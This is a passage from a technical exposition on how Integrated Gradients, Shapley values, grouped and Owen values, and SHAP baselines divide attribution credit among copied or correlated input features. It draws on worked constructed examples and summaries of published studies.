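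Copies that the network does not use do not affect how credit is divided. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves that adding any number of players that never contribute leaves the other players' Shapley values unchanged. If a network received nine copies but computed only c1 × o, then c1 and o would get 1/2 each.

In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022), Feng, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods agree on any sum of single-feature terms and products of different features. This covers the product and the mean. They found only modest differences in simulations with fitted neural networks, including one that involved a maximum, and they recommend using whichever method is more convenient. However, they drew all features independently, so none repeated another. With nine copies and a maximum, switching methods changes the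 option feature's share of the credit from 0.9 to 0.5.

With a different payoff, a copied feature can gain credit at another feature's expense. *What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2022) measures how much each fact about a person, such as age or gender, helps to single that person out in a database. It measures this in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Suppose that two facts are worth 1 bit each on average when known alone and 1.5 bits together. Each then has a Shapley value of 0.75. If the database also holds an exact copy of the first fact, the paper's formulas give the two copies 0.42 each, or 0.83 together, up from 0.75. The second fact gets 0.67, down from 0.75. In this game, knowing one copy means knowing the other, as it also does in conditional SHAP.

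### Why merging copies does not change their IG total

IG has a property that Shapley values lack: the signed total over the copies equals the attribution that a single merged feature would receive. The proof uses the chain rule. Let

g(c, o) = f(c, c, …, c, o)

be the function that results from feeding one merged feature c into all k positions. Its slope with respect to c is the sum of the slopes at the separate positions:

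∂g/∂c = ∂f/∂c1 + ∂f/∂c2 + … + ∂f/∂cₖ

Each slope on the right belongs to a point where all the copies are equal. Now suppose that every copy starts from the same baseline value c′ and ends at the same input value c. The copies then stay equal along the whole of IG's straight line, so the equation holds at every point on it. Averaging both sides along the line and multiplying by c − c′ gives

IG of c in g = IG of c1 in f + IG of c2 in f + … + IG of cₖ in f

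The copies must share the same baseline value. If the baseline for the constructed recommender had c1 = 0 but c2 = 1, then c2 would not change between baseline and input. The constructed margin's attributions would be +9 for c1 and 0 for c2, and the context's total would rise from 0 to 9. A real row of data used as the baseline always meets this condition, because the copies agree in every such row, but a baseline that draws each position's value separately may not meet it.

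Merging copies is also different from adding them to a network. For the constructed product of nine copies, the merged function is c⁹ × o, and IG gives o one tenth of the credit whether the context occupies nine positions or one. That share comes from the shape of c⁹, which stays close to 0 until c is nearly 1. If the context can only be 0 or 1, the values of c⁹ in between don't affect any real prediction, but IG's path still passes through them.

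The table's last row shows that Shapley values lack the merging property. With nine copies of the context and a maximum, the copies' Shapley values add up to 0.1, while a single merged feature would get 0.5.

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, prove a more general result. IG's total for a group of features does not change if we re-encode the group by any reversible linear formula, with or without added constants, and Baseline Shapley's total can. Their example is a model of the probability that a borrower defaults:

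f = σ(−10 + x1 + 2x2 + x3)

where x1 counts payments less than three months late, x2 counts payments more than three months late, x3 is income, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Take x1 = 0, x2 = 40 and x3 = 20, with a baseline of zeros. Either x2 or x3 alone raises the probability from almost 0 to almost 1, so Baseline Shapley gives the late payments about 1/2. A bank could also record the total number of late payments in place of x1. The model then becomes σ(−10 + t + x2 + x3), where t is that total, with t = x2 = 40. Now three features can each do the job alone, and the two that describe late payments get about 2/3 between them.

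IG gives the late payments about 0.8 under both encodings because it divides the rise in proportion to the terms inside the logistic function, and the late payments contribute 80 out of 100 either way.

In this example, interchangeable descriptions of the same payments raised their share under Shapley values, whereas interchangeable copies lowered their share in the constructed maximum. The results differ because income can replace the late payments in the credit model, while nothing can replace o in the constructed maximum. In the credit model, each extra description of the payments makes income less likely to join first.

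IG's total credit for a group of features is guaranteed to stay the same only when the features are re-encoded linearly. Chen, Chen and Ye also consider a bankruptcy model whose inputs are a company's assets and retained earnings. In their numerical example, replacing the earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets, a nonlinear change, moves IG's total for the pair from 0.58 to 0.49, although the model's predictions stay the same.

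### Splitting and merging in cost-sharing theory

Economists who study cost sharing face the same issue when customers can register under several names or combine their orders. Customers can manipulate a pricing rule if either tactic lowers what they pay.

Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, studied customers who each order a whole number of units of some good and must share the total cost. The Aumann–Shapley rule, whose continuous form is IG, charges each customer the sum of the Shapley values of their units. Sprumont proved that it is the only rule that is additive, charges nothing to anyone who causes no cost, and never lets customers gain by merging or splitting their orders. The first two properties closely resemble IG's linearity and unused-feature rules.

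Sundararajan and Najmi compared the two methods on the cube of x1 + x2, which shows what can go wrong without the third property. Suppose two customers order 5 units and 1 unit, so the total cost is 6³ = 216. Under Baseline Shapley, they pay 170 and 46. If the larger customer registers as five customers with one unit each, all six customers pay 36, so the larger customer's total rises to 180. The smaller customer pays 10 less, although its order has not changed. Under IG, the larger customer pays 180 and the smaller pays 36 in both cases.

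Each copy of a feature holds the full value, unlike the parts of an order that a customer has split. The chain-rule argument covers both cases because the copies and the parts all move from baseline to input in fixed proportion.

IG's signed total for the copies needs no further correction for the number of positions they occupy. A SHAP total may need one, which involves grouping the copies before calculating SHAP values.

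### Grouped Shapley values

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features instead of single features. Each group is either wholly present or wholly absent, so copies in the same group always take the same value if they share a baseline value. The calculation then avoids impossible inputs such as c1 = 1 with c2 = 0.

Grouping features also greatly reduces computation. Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 features to 5 groups reduces the number of terms in the sum by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

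A shortcut for crediting a group is to add up the SHAP values of its individual features. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) calls the result a trivial group explainer, because the grouping plays no part in the calculation. Jullum and colleagues prove that the shortcut gives the grouped value if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. For Baseline Shapley, the first condition is sufficient, by linearity and the rule for unused features. The constructed margin meets this condition, so its signed total of 0 was correct.

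Jullum and colleagues also compared the two calculations in simulations with ten features. For a linear model with added products of features from different groups, the results differed little when the features were independent and differed more as the correlation between groups grew. The small difference for independent features agrees with the constructed mean, which is also a sum of two-feature products.

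Jullum and colleagues report large differences for another model, with terms such as ab² that join features from different groups, even when all the features were independent. Grouping cannot explain these differences, because each term involves only two features, one from each of two groups, and its credit splits the same way whether or not those features are grouped with others. Sampling error is a more likely cause, since they estimated the payoffs from 1,000 random draws.

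The gap between sums and grouped values also appears with real data. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict income from four census variables such as education and marital status. Software usually turns such a variable into several columns of zeros and ones, one per category. The columns jointly encode one fact, though they are not copies of each other. Adding up the columns' SHAP values instead of treating the columns as one player changed the ranking of the four variables for 10 per cent of the 5,000 people tested. For one person, education looked important under the sum but unimportant under the grouped value.

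In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, a later version of the work, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove that when a variable's encoded columns are treated as a group, the group's Shapley value equals the one the original variable would have had without encoding. Summing the columns' separate Shapley values generally gives a different result.

### Owen values

A grouped Shapley value gives one number for the group. Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also divide that number among the members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines them as Shapley values calculated only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

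Two copies, c1 and c2, and one option feature, o, can join in six orders. The Owen calculation leaves out the two that put o between the copies, c1–o–c2 and c2–o–c1. In the remaining four, o comes first twice and last twice. Its Owen value is therefore 1/2 for the constructed product, where the last feature to join gets the credit, and 1/2 for the constructed maximum, where o gets the credit unless it joins first. The ordinary Shapley values for o, 1/3 and 2/3, differ only because they include the two excluded orders, in which a copy gets the credit for the product and o gets the credit for the maximum. With k copies, each copy's Owen value is 1/(2k) in all three constructed functions.

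*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the Owen value as a two-step process and lists five properties, all of which only the Owen value satisfies together. Four are much like those of the Shapley value. The fifth, component symmetry, requires that groups that contribute equally receive the same total credit, however many members they have.

The SHAP documentation describes a method called Partition SHAP, which computes Owen values. It uses a hierarchy of features, with small groups nested inside larger ones, and gives a group of correlated features the credit it would get as a single unit. With a balanced hierarchy, computing time grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

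A hierarchy that keeps copies together can still affect how much credit they get. For example, suppose a model computes c × o1 × o2, where c is the context and o1 and o2 are copies of an option feature, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. As three separate players, they get 1/3 each. If the hierarchy first separates the context from the two option features, the context gets 1/2 and the option features get 1/4 each.

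### What grouping hides

Jullum and colleagues warn that there is no gold standard for choosing groups and that grouping can hide the contribution of a single feature. The choice is easier for exact copies, because all positions that hold the same feature belong in one group, while different context features should stay in separate groups. If the recommender also received the user's age beside each film, the two age positions would form a second group. If all four positions were in one group, a negative effect of age could hide a positive effect of the free evening.

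A grouped value also does not show which copy the network uses. The context's grouped value is 1/2 whether the network computes c1 × o or c9 × o. Owen values can separate these two networks, because they assign the context's half to c1 in one case and to c9 in the other. They cannot separate the constructed product, mean and maximum, where every copy gets the same amount. For those, ordinary Shapley values are more informative about how the network combines its inputs, though they are a poor guide to how much the context matters.

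A group total also hides cancellation. In the constructed margin, the group's total of 0 is the sum of +9 and −9. Reporting the separate values next to the total shows that the network uses both positions.

Chen, Chen and Ye argue that grouped Shapley values are better than IG totals because they respond sensibly when a group's features grow. Their example is

f = σ(−10 + 10x1 + 10x2 − 10x3)

with x1 and x2 in one group. Raising x1 from 2 to 4, with the other two features at 2 and a baseline of zeros, can only make the output larger. But IG's total for the group falls from 2.0 to 1.5, and the sum of the Baseline Shapley values falls from 1.33 to 1.16. The grouped value stays at 1. They found the same problem in a model trained on real credit records. When one of a borrower's late payments became later still, the total credit for late payments fell under IG and Baseline Shapley but not under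 Owen values.

This is an advantage if a larger risk should never mean less credit. But in the example, the grouped calculation gives x3 no credit, although x3 lowers the sum inside the logistic function by 20. With or without x3, the output is close to 1 when the group is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Under IG, the group's total falls because x3's credit goes from −1.0 before the change to −0.5 after it, which leaves less negative credit to offset.

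Another way to score a group is by its joint value, the drop in output when the whole group is removed. *TempShap* (2026), a method for time-series forecasts, compares its scores with the joint value in a test with two equally noisy copies of one signal, and one of them gives the pair approximately that value. Joint values are easy to interpret, but they do not generally satisfy completeness. In the constructed maximum, removing all the copies lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing o. The two joint values add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of an output of 1.

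## How training makes the split between copies unstable

SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide credit among copies after training has set the network's weights. When several inputs always hold the same value, many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions but have very different attributions.

### Weights that the data do not determine

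A constructed network with one output and two copies of a context feature is enough to show this. It computes

f = w1c1 + w2c2

Both copies equal c in every training example, so the output is always (w1 + w2)c. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights but not the weights themselves. If the correct output is c, any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect predictions. For an input with c = 1 and a baseline of zeros, IG and Baseline Shapley give each copy an attribution equal to its weight:

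| Constructed weights w1 and w2 | Output when c = 1 | Attributions of c1 and c2 | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 100 and −99 | 1 | 100 and −99 | 19,801 |

The second row makes c2 look irrelevant, and the third makes it appear to lower the output strongly. Each description is correct for its own formula, because the formulas give different outputs when the copies disagree. If a fault set c2 to 0 while c1 stayed at 1, the constructed output would stay at 1 with weights of 1 and 0 but jump to 100 with weights of 100 and −99. No training example shows which output is right.

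### Gradient descent preserves the initial difference

Networks usually start with random weights. Gradient descent then moves each weight repeatedly by a small step against the slope of the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. For the constructed network, the chain rule gives the two slopes as

∂L/∂w1 = average of (∂L/∂f × c1)

∂L/∂w2 = average of (∂L/∂f × c2)

where the average runs over the training examples. Since c1 = c2 in every example, the two slopes are the same number, g. With a step size of η, the updates are

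w1 ← w1 − ηg

w2 ← w2 − ηg

and the difference w1 − w2 never changes. Suppose the constructed weights start at 0.3 and −0.1. Their sum has to rise from 0.2 to 1, so each weight rises by 0.4, and they end at 0.7 and 0.3. Another random start, at −0.5 and 0.5, ends at 0 and 1. The attributions at c = 1 are the same numbers, so c1 gets most of the credit after one training run and none after the other.

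The argument also holds for the first layer of a deeper network. Each hidden unit has a separate weight for each copy, and the slopes for the two weights are equal, so their initial difference lasts through training. This difference doesn't affect IG's total for the copies, which depends only on how the network behaves when the copies have equal values.

In the constructed film recommender, training would not change the context's weight, w. The logits are wc1 + o1 and wc2 + o2, and cross-entropy depends only on the margin between them. The slope of that margin with respect to w is c1 − c2, which is always 0. If w started at 9, it would stay at 9, and the copies would keep attributions of +9 and −9 for the margin.

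A penalty on squared weights shrinks the difference between the copies' weights. Adding (λ/2)(w1² + w2²) to the loss adds λw1 to the slope for w1 and λw2 to the slope for w2, so each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.001, a difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.15 after 1,000 steps and to 0.003 after 5,000. The weights approach an equal split, which has the smallest sum of squares for any given total. In the recommender, the same penalty would shrink w towards 0. A penalty on absolute weights would not determine the split, because weights of 1 and 0 receive the same penalty as weights of 1/2 and 1/2.

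Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* describes the general problem that two models can agree on infinitely many inputs while their gradients differ widely. As a remedy, it proposes training models to be smooth. For the constructed linear network, this is the same as the squared-weight penalty, because the slopes are the weights.

Some evidence suggests that initial weights matter in practice. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training examples, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used IG and three other methods to compare attributions between networks that predicted the same class for the same input. On three tabular datasets, changing the initial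 weights generally gave the least overlap among the top-ranked features. On two image datasets, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects. These results are consistent with the derivation but don't test it directly, because the experiment did not isolate copies.

### From exact copies to correlated features

Exact copies are the extreme case of correlation. Suppose that x1 and x2 are standardised features with correlation ρ, and that a linear model moves an amount δ of weight from x2 to x1. Its output changes by δ(x1 − x2), and the average squared change is

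2(1 − ρ)δ²

Moving from weights of 1/2 and 1/2 to weights of 1 and 0 means δ = 0.5. The average squared change in the output is 0.5 if the features are uncorrelated, but only 0.005, about half a per cent of the output's variance, if their correlation is 0.99. At that correlation, the attributions change from an equal split to all or nothing, but the predictions stay nearly the same.

Training also corrects the difference between the two weights slowly. When gradient descent with learning rate η minimises half the mean squared error, each step multiplies the error in the weights' sum by 1 − η(1 + ρ) and the error in their difference by 1 − η(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.99, the sum converges about 199 times as fast as the difference. If training stops once the predictions are good, much of the initial difference may remain.

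More data help here, unlike with exact copies. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use a classical bound for linear models: with n examples and noise variance σ², the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is at least

2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

When two features have a correlation of 0.99, estimating the difference between their weights equally well takes 100 times as many examples as it would if they were uncorrelated. No number of examples is enough if the correlation is exactly 1.

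### Networks trained on simulated sea temperatures

In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) tested how correlation and the amount of data affect attributions in neural networks. Their inputs were simulated maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, each a feature. They took the correlations between cells from real observations and strengthened them in steps, giving nine levels. The target was a sum of separate functions, one per cell, so the true contribution of every cell was known.

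For each level, Krell and colleagues trained networks on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 examples. Each condition had ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights, for a total of 360. They explained the networks with Kernel SHAP and slope times input. They did not run IG because an earlier study on this type of benchmark had found that it performed almost identically to slope times input.

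Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the attributions and the true contributions. With 1,000 examples, the average rose at first, perhaps because the task became easier, but agreement also varied considerably more from one attribution to another. With a million examples, nearly all the attributions matched the true contributions closely, even at the highest correlations. The bound for linear models would suggest this result, since none of the cells were exact copies.

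Agreement between retrained networks also correlated with agreement with the truth. Krell and colleagues suggest treating low agreement between networks as a warning sign when the truth is unknown, and the retraining check is based on this idea.

They also grouped neighbouring cells into square blocks. Using two-by-two blocks instead of single cells substantially raised agreement with the truth, which suggests that the networks mostly disagreed about how to divide credit among close neighbours. Summing the SHAP values of the cells in each block gave almost the same result as treating the block as one player. Krell and colleagues take this as evidence that SHAP described each network accurately and that the networks themselves differed.

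That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because these networks had learned to approximate a sum of separate functions. For such a sum, summed and grouped Baseline Shapley values are equal whatever the correlations. Two other measures support the same conclusion more directly. They test whether changing highly credited cells changes the output more, and their scores stayed roughly level as the correlations grew.

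### Why one ranking cannot fit every retrained model

Many studies report only a ranking of features by importance. Caraker and colleagues consider three properties that such a ranking might have:

- Faithful: it places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: it places one feature above the other in every pair.

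These terms have narrower meanings here than usual. A ranking can be faithful in this sense even if the attributions are misleading, and a "complete" ranking is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.

The three properties conflict whenever two equally acceptable models rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one model gives feature A more credit than B, and another gives B more than A. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say A above B. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second model.

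The proof is short because it assumes that training produces models with opposite feature rankings, which is harder to establish. Caraker and colleagues argue that this happens when two features have interchangeable roles in the data. Swapping the features inside a model then gives another model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. If the training procedure has no built-in preference between the features, both models are equally likely. For exact copies, the swap always works because it leaves every prediction on real data unchanged.

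High correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable. When Caraker and colleagues retrained a model on breast tumour measurements, the worst perimeter and the worst area, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks 48 per cent of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, did so only 2 per cent of the time.

The changes in order between perimeter and area reflected more than trivial differences, such as 0.501 against 0.499. Their average absolute SHAP values were close, at 0.940 and 0.901, but the reported figures imply that the gap between them had a standard deviation of about 0.26 across models.

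Caraker and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP does not remove the conflict for correlated features with equal effects and symmetrical roles. Exact copies are an exception because the value of one determines the value of the other. Conditional SHAP therefore always gives both copies equal credit, whether the constructed weights are 1 and 0 or 100 and −99.

### What the evidence shows for boosted trees

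Most of the experiments in *The Attribution Impossibility* concern boosted trees, which are sequences of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe how this makes credit uneven in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. If the first tree happens to use one of two correlated features, the remaining errors make later trees slightly more likely to use that feature too, and its advantage can build up. In their simulations, credit became more concentrated as a single model gained trees, but not when they divided the same number of trees among independently trained models and averaged the results.

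Caraker and colleagues predict that the favoured feature will have 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, or 5.3 times when the correlation ρ is 0.9. This overstates the effect. When they counted how often real trees used each feature at that correlation, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

Their survey covered 77 public datasets. For each one, they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one such pair differed from the majority order in more than 10 per cent of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 per cent) were unstable. The figure was 35 per cent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent for the rest.

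Caraker and colleagues regard 68 per cent as a lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But the measure can also overstate instability, since one pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable. They calculate that a pair with a true minority of 5 per cent has a 7.5 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 such pairs, all independent, the chance of at least one crossing it would be about 90 per cent. The survey shows that some instability is common in boosted trees, but not that most rankings of correlated features are unreliable.

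### What the evidence shows for neural networks

The formula for boosted trees does not carry over to neural networks, because they do not build their predictions one tree at a time. The swapping argument does apply, since a network's input weights can be swapped, but it gives no estimate of how uneven the credit will be. Caraker and colleagues also sketch an extension to very wide networks, but they label it a conjecture.

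Their main experiment on networks used 20 small networks and only the breast tumour data. Kernel SHAP's rankings were unstable for 380 of the 435 feature pairs (87 per cent), compared with 37 per cent for XGBoost. Perimeter and area swapped order 40 per cent of the time.

Kernel SHAP relies on random samples, so some of this instability could have been noise in the explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP values can vary between runs even when the model and the input stay fixed. To check, Caraker and colleagues explained one network 20 times with different background samples. Only 11 per cent of pairs were unstable, and perimeter and area never changed places, so retraining was the main cause of the instability.

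However, the 435 pairs include every possible pair of the 30 features, not just the correlated ones, so the 87 per cent does not measure the effect of correlation. Most of the experiments also used a different division of the data into training and test sets for each training run. When Caraker and colleagues kept the division fixed for XGBoost, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. They report no such comparison for networks.

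### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models independently and averages their attributions. Averaging over M models divides the variance of each attribution by M. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 boosted-tree models reduced the rate of rank changes within correlated groups from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent.

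The full procedure trains 200 models with varied settings, discards the less accurate ones and averages up to 30 that rely on different features. Simply retraining with new random seeds can work about as well. In the simulations in Caraker and colleagues' paper on first-mover bias, both approaches scored about 0.98 for stability, where 1 is perfect, at a correlation of 0.9, and a single model scored 0.96. On the breast tumour data, the full procedure scored 0.93, retraining with new seeds 0.86 and a single model 0.38.

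Some pairs of features need far more models. Perimeter and area still changed order 30 per cent of the time when averaged over 25 models. Caraker and colleagues report that this fell to zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so every average of that size would have used the same models. Their formula requires about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5 per cent.

If two features are interchangeable, averaging alone cannot settle their order, because their averages will still differ slightly by chance. DASH therefore has to report a tie when the difference is small compared with its standard error, which leaves the ranking incomplete. The averages also don't describe any particular model, so someone who wants to know what would happen if one copy failed in the network they are using needs that network's own attributions. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting these alongside the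 average when debugging a model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* also averages absolute SHAP values, so retraining does not remove the error that comes from dropping the signs of copies. If the constructed recommender's context had a weight of 9 after one training run and −9 after another, each copy would still average 9 for the margin, even though the signed total would be zero in every run.

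## Baselines and inputs the network never saw

Changing the baseline can alter attributions as much as retraining does, even though the network stays the same. IG multiplies a feature's average slope by its distance from its baseline value, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, however steep the slope. Baseline Shapley also gives it zero, because replacing the feature with its baseline value changes nothing. The distance also scales every other attribution, so, as *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) notes, the inputs farthest from the baseline get the most weight.

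Integrated Gradients (IG) gives dark pixels little or no credit when the baseline is black, the usual choice for photographs. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), IG heatmaps with a zero baseline mostly fail to highlight dark objects. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin photographs because melanomas are dark and would get almost no credit.

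The same thing happens to categories. A one-hot code gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others, so a zero baseline gives those others an attribution of zero. Suppose a film's score goes up by 2 for a comedy, 5 for a drama and nothing for a horror film. A comedy has the code (1, 0, 0), and against a baseline of zeros its columns get attributions of 2, 0 and 0. Against a drama baseline, (0, 1, 0), they get 2, −5 and 0, because the film gains 2 by being a comedy and loses 5 by not being a drama. The zero baseline also represents a film with no genre, which never occurs in training.

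### One choice, four baselines

In the constructed recommender, the second film has no favourite actor, so o2 = 0 and a zero baseline gives it no credit for the margin. Other baselines give other answers for the same network, user and films:

| Baseline (c1, o1, c2, o2) for the constructed margin | c1 | o1 | c2 | o2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0): busy evening, no favourite actors | +9 | +1 | −9 | 0 |
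| (1, 0, 1, 0): free evening, no favourite actors | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1): free evening, favourite actors in both films | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½): average input, if each feature is 1 half the time | +4.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |

IG and Baseline Shapley give the same result in every row. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, but all four constructed baselines have a margin of exactly 0, so this advice gives no reason to prefer one over another.

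Each row uses a different baseline. In the second row, the baseline is a pair of films without favourite actors, on the same evening, and the credit goes to the actor in the first film. In the third, both baseline films have a favourite actor, and the credit goes to the absence of one in the second film. Both rows correctly describe why the program chooses the first film. The first row's baseline also changes the evening, which adds the copies' +9 and −9 without affecting the choice.

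The same-context baseline, (1, 0, 1, 0), works even for a single logit. The first film's constructed logit rises from 9 at that baseline to 10 at the input, and o1 gets the whole difference. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a similar choice for rejected loan applicants, who may want an explanation based only on things they can change. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets an attribution of zero.

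But such a zero comes from the baseline and is not evidence about the network. In the constructed variant with logits c1 × o1 and c2 × o2, the context does affect the choice, yet with the baseline (1, 0, 1, 0) the context gets 0 and the favourite actor gets 1. To find out whether the context matters, we need a baseline that changes all copies of the context together.

The average baseline fixes the zero for o2, but the copies still get credit of ±4.5. It also represents an impossible evening, one that is half free. Averaging attributions over real baseline rows, as GradientSHAP does, avoids that problem, but the copies still get ±4.5 on average.

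Another difficulty is that zero is a legitimate value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that a baseline value can mean either a real input that happens to have that value or a placeholder for a missing feature. In the constructed recommender, c = 0 means that the evening is busy, not that information about the evening is missing.

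### Moving the zero point

The meaning of a zero input often depends on arbitrary choices in data preparation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. Adding the sum of each first-layer unit's weights to its constant term cancels the shift exactly, so both networks have the same weights, slopes and accuracy (98.3 per cent).

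IG with a baseline of zeros still gave the two networks different heatmaps. Zero is the black background in the first encoding but the white of the pen strokes in the second, so a fully white pixel gets no credit there. The heatmaps matched when Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline in both encodings.

The constructed recommender behaves the same way. If we code a free evening as 0 and a busy one as −1, and add 9 to each logit to compensate, every prediction stays the same. With a zero baseline, the copies' attributions for the user with a free evening are now 0 and 0 instead of +9 and −9. For a user with a busy evening, they are now −9 and +9 instead of 0 and 0.

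Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it. This time, every IG baseline they tried failed, including the black one, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmap. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that IG and Baseline Shapley attributions do not change when a feature's units or zero point change, provided the baseline changes with them, so using a black image with the checkerboard added as the baseline would have restored the original attributions.

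The experiment is therefore a reason to choose a baseline by its meaning rather than its numerical value. It does not prove that IG must fail under such shifts, but the analyst has to know about a shift to adjust the baseline for it. Kindermans and colleagues note that a poor baseline is harder to notice in audio or text, because people cannot easily inspect the result by eye.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how ordinary data preparation affects attributions. They simulated outcomes that were sums of 12 separate feature effects of equal strength, trained networks on them, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects over 1,000 test cases, repeating each setting 200 times. With a zero baseline, attributions were less accurate and less stable when numeric features were unscaled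 or divided only by their largest absolute value, and the problem worsened as the effects became less linear. Coding categories as the integers 1, 2, 3 and so on had a similar effect. Using each feature's average as the baseline largely fixed the problem, as did centring the data on zero beforehand.

Koenen and Wright measured accuracy with a correlation, which ignores constant shifts. If a network had learned an exact sum of separate effects, a new baseline would only shift each feature's attributions by a constant, and the correlation would not change. The loss of accuracy therefore probably reflects how the fitted networks behaved between zero and the data, where training had done little to constrain them.

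A correlation also can't reveal that a feature at its baseline value gets zero attribution. In another simulation, Koenen and Wright gave networks 20 features, only half of which mattered, and picked the ten with the largest absolute attributions for each case. Methods with a single baseline, even the average, were clearly worse at separating the features that mattered from the rest than Deep SHAP, which averages over many baselines. None of these simulations included correlated features, so they provide no evidence about copied features.

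### Inputs in which the copies disagree

SHAP switches features on and off separately, even when they are copies of each other. The constructed recommender's four features form 16 sets, and 8 of these contain exactly one of the two context copies. For those 8 sets, a zero baseline makes the program score one film for a free evening and the other for a busy one. With nine copies of a feature, only 2 of the 512 on-off patterns have the copies all on or all off.

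These inputs are off-distribution, meaning that nothing like them occurs in the training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model with features X1, X2 and their product X3. Replacing X3 alone produces a row in which X3 is no longer the product of X1 and X2, and the model has learned little about such rows.

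Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, state the problem in general form. If an expression such as c1 − c2 equals zero for all real data, it can enter a network's formula anywhere without changing a single real prediction. It can still change the SHAP values. Take the constructed function

f = c1 × o + M(c1 − c2)² × o

with all three features at 1 and a baseline of zeros. On every input with equal copies, f is simply c1 × o, whatever the number M. The attributions are:

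| Constructed function | c1 | c2 | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley, M = 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Baseline Shapley, M = 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| IG, any M | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

So the network's behaviour on inputs it never saw can distort the option feature's score as well as how credit is divided among the copies. Treating the copies as one player helps, but adding up their scores does not, because their total also changes, from 0.5 to −0.5.

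IG avoids the distortion because the copies stay equal along its whole path, where the extra term and its slopes are zero. But the slope for c1 still measures what happens when c1 moves and c2 does not. If we remove the square, so that the extra term is M(c1 − c2) × o, and keep M = 3, IG gives the copies 2 and −1.5. Their total is still 0.5, and so is the score for the option feature, o. Under IG, that total and o's score depend only on inputs in which the copies agree, while the individual copies' scores also depend on inputs just beside the path.

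The intermediate inputs on IG's path can also be unrealistic, but Sundararajan and Najmi consider them less unrealistic than those of Baseline Shapley. If the input is a photograph and the baseline is a black image, IG uses dimmer versions of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley uses images that mix original and black pixels.

Frye and colleagues tested how often such mixtures produce wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 features were near-copies, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector found these points perfectly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless the five contradicting features had the five largest SHAP values. When replacement values were drawn independently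 of the known features, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at minimal noise and two thirds at the highest noise. Drawing replacements that fitted the known features made errors far rarer.

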